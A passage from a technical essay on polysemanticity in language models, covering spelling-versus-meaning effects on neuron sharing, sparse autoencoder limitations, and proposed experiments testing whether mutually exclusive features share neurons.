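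Compact codes have the opposite requirement, because they work only if one language is present at a time. Three on-off neurons can label eight languages with the patterns 000 to 111, with each neuron on for four languages. If Korean is 001 and French is 010, a token that turned on the neurons for both would produce 011, the label of a third language. Whether this code counts as superposition depends on whether we call the eight languages or the three digits the features. It is unclear whether trained language models use codes like this, but if they do, the languages that share these neurons should have a lift near zero.

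### Words with one spelling and several meanings

Some apparent polysemanticity comes from neurons that detect a word's spelling. Ait Hou and Hwa used four types of sentence pair to separate spelling from meaning. The pairs came from SemCor, a collection of English text in which people had labelled the meanings of words.

| Word | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| same | same | "bank" as a lender in both sentences |
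| same | different | "bank" as a lender and as the side of a river |
| different | same | two synonyms |
| different | different | two unrelated words |

They measured the effect of a shared word with a ratio of average similarities:

R = (same word, different meaning − different word, same meaning) / (same word and meaning − different word and meaning)

If sharing a word adds F to the similarity and sharing a meaning adds M, then R = (F − M)/(F + M), and the word's share of the total effect is (1 + R)/2. In Llama 2 70B, R averages 0.45 across the layers, so the word would account for nearly three quarters of the effect. In Pythia 12B and Llama 2 13B, R is about 0.91 in the first layer and falls below 0.3 in some later layers.

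This calculation assumes that the effects of word and meaning add up. Ait Hou and Hwa checked for an interaction between the two and found it was always smaller than 0.04. But in Llama 2 70B, the similarities for the two mixed types differ by only about 0.04, so the exact share is uncertain for that model.

The study also examined neurons that standard scores flag as polysemantic. About 57% of the pairs of inputs that activated these neurons contained the same word. This figure applies only to the study's data, which consists of words with several meanings, so it does not mean that 57% of polysemanticity is measurement error.

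Sparse autoencoders did not remove the problem. Depending on the model and layer, between 18% and 36% of the features that were active for a word responded about equally to both of its meanings. A dictionary four times as large gave similar results. Ait Hou and Hwa interpret such features as detectors of word form, but their main example, feature 5132 in a GPT-2 dictionary, fits this poorly. It responded about equally to both meanings of 232 words, including "foot", "church" and "dance", and was active on 47.5% of all inputs. Those words have no spelling in common. The feature may represent something broad that is unrelated to the difference between each word's meanings.

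The study used only English text, but words spelled the same in two languages should cause the same difficulty. Examples are "die" in English and German, and "pain", which means bread in French. A researcher could easily mistake a neuron that detects the token "pain" for evidence that exclusive features share neurons, when the neuron responds to both meanings because they share a spelling. The two meanings of "bank" cause the same problem within English.

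The four-part comparison would also work across languages. English "pain" and French "pain" have the same spelling but different meanings, while English "bread" and French "pain" share only a meaning. "Table" shares both spelling and meaning across the two languages, and an unrelated pair of words would share neither. If spelling causes the overlap, the two uses of "pain" should activate more of the same neurons than "bread" and its French translation do, especially in the early layers.

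### Comparing features that share neurons with features that don't

To test whether training tends to put mutually exclusive features on the same neurons, researchers could measure how often features that share neurons occur together. They would train a sparse autoencoder on the activations of an MLP layer and list the neurons on which each feature has a large positive weight. For each pair of features that share a neuron, they would choose a control pair from the same layer whose features occur at the same two frequencies but share no neurons. They would then compare the two groups' lift, which is how often a pair occurs together divided by how often it would by chance.

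Matching the frequencies is essential, because rare features might share neurons more often and also occur together less. Matching the layer matters because early layers contain many phrase features, most of which exclude each other anyway. The possible explanations lead to different predictions:

| Main reason for sharing | Lift of sharing pairs compared with controls |
|---|---|
| mutual exclusivity | lower |
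| rarity | similar, but with few very high values |
| accident of initialization | the same |
| accident, followed by removal of pairs that interfere | the same at first, then lower |
| constructive interference | higher |
| computing a product of two features | higher |

A lower average lift would not by itself show that exclusivity matters, since it could mean only that networks separate features that often occur together. Researchers would also need to compare exclusive pairs with independent pairs of the same frequency. If the exclusive pairs share neurons more often, exclusivity has an effect beyond rarity. Checkpoints from training would then help show whether exclusive features tend to share neurons from the start or whether training gradually separates non-exclusive features.

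The choice of average also matters. In the ten-context example, 90% of pairs have a lift of 0 and the rest have a lift of 10, so the mean is 1 but the median is 0. Most pairs of rare features will never co-occur in a sample of ordinary size, so researchers would have to pool the pairs and divide the total observed co-occurrences by the total expected. For example, 10,000 independent pairs of features that are each active at one token in 10,000 should produce 1,000 co-occurrences in 10 million tokens.

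Features with weights of opposite signs on the same neuron need a separate analysis. In some of Prieto and colleagues' models, training put anti-correlated features in opposite directions, while in others it gave correlated features similar directions. If both types of overlap were combined, a low lift for one and a high lift for the other could cancel out.

The list of features would be the least reliable part of this test. According to *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025), two autoencoders trained on Llama 3 8B with different random seeds shared only 30% of their features. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) reports better agreement for small dictionaries, with matches for 91.8% of features in dictionaries of 512 but only 54.5% in dictionaries of 32,768. Researchers could use only the features that recur, but those may not be typical.

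Autoencoders may also distort the co-occurrence rates that the test is meant to measure. The method in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) provably recovers all features only if their co-occurrence stays below a threshold, so a dictionary may miss features that often occur together. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) argues that autoencoders mix such features even if they are uncorrelated. Features that often occur together and share neurons may be especially hard to separate, since their directions are similar. If the dictionary missed them, the remaining pairs that share neurons would have lower lift, and exclusivity would look more important than it is.

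The sparsity penalty could have a similar effect, because it discourages an autoencoder from activating two similar directions at once, even if the network represents both features. Researchers could avoid these problems for languages, formats and known phrases by measuring co-occurrence from labels on the text.

Some pairs of mutually exclusive features share neurons because the features resemble each other, so the control pairs should match the pairs that share neurons in spelling and in effect on the output. Otherwise, the English and French meanings of "pain" would count as evidence that exclusivity causes neuron sharing, and so would the many features that Bricken and colleagues found for "the" in different kinds of text.

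As of October 2026, no one appears to have published this comparison for a language model. A related study, *Signal in the Noise* (Gong, Lai and colleagues, 2025), found that some pairs of seemingly unrelated features overlap in both Pythia 70M and GPT-2 Small, which is evidence against purely random sharing. The overlap could reflect exclusivity, or a similarity between the features that the study's measure of meaning missed.

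### Changing which contexts occur together

Even a clear difference in lift would be only a correlation. A stronger test would be to train two models from the same starting weights, one on a corpus that separates two contexts and the other on a version of that corpus that mixes them.

Suppose the contexts are French and Go code. The mixed corpus needs tokens at which both features are active, such as a Go variable named "compteur", the French word for a counter. Alternating French paragraphs with blocks of Go would not be enough, because each token would still belong to only one context. The separated corpus would contain the same programs with English names, plus enough extra French prose to keep French as common as in the mixed corpus.

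Researchers would then count the neurons that serve both French and Go features in each model. They would do the same for French and US patents, which stay separate in both corpora. If this second count also changed, the change would reflect a general difference between the models.

If training puts French and Go features on the same neurons because they rarely occur together, the model trained on mixed text should have fewer shared neurons. The drop should be largest for common features, such as "this token is a variable name", because features for rare phrases would hardly interfere in either model. If the starting weights determine which features share neurons, the number of shared neurons should stay about the same, and many of the same features should share neurons in both models because their starting weights were identical. Constructive interference could increase sharing in the mixed-text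 model if French and Go features began to predict each other. Repeating the experiment with several sets of starting weights would show how much the results vary by chance.

A third corpus that alternates paragraphs of French and Go would help identify the unit of text over which exclusivity matters. If this corpus also reduced neuron sharing, then having both languages in the same document would matter, even though no token would belong to both. This might happen because attention carries information about one context to tokens in the other.

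No one appears to have published this experiment on a language model either. The closest work uses toy models. Elhage and colleagues varied whether features occur together, while Prieto and colleagues used the co-occurrence of words in Wikipedia and repeated their main results with OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. In both cases, the statistics of the data affected how training arranged the features. But the compressed layers in these experiments have no nonlinearity, so the results concern shared directions rather than shared neurons.

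Researchers could run a small experiment by training the model from *Incidental polysemanticity* on Huang and Hahn's artificial data, which has two groups of 20 mutually exclusive features. The data has 380 exclusive pairs within the groups and 400 independent pairs between them, so if neuron sharing did not depend on exclusivity, about 49% of the pairs that share a neuron would be exclusive. With 40 neurons, the formula for accidental sharing predicts about 10 polysemantic neurons per model, so 100 models would provide roughly 1,000 cases.
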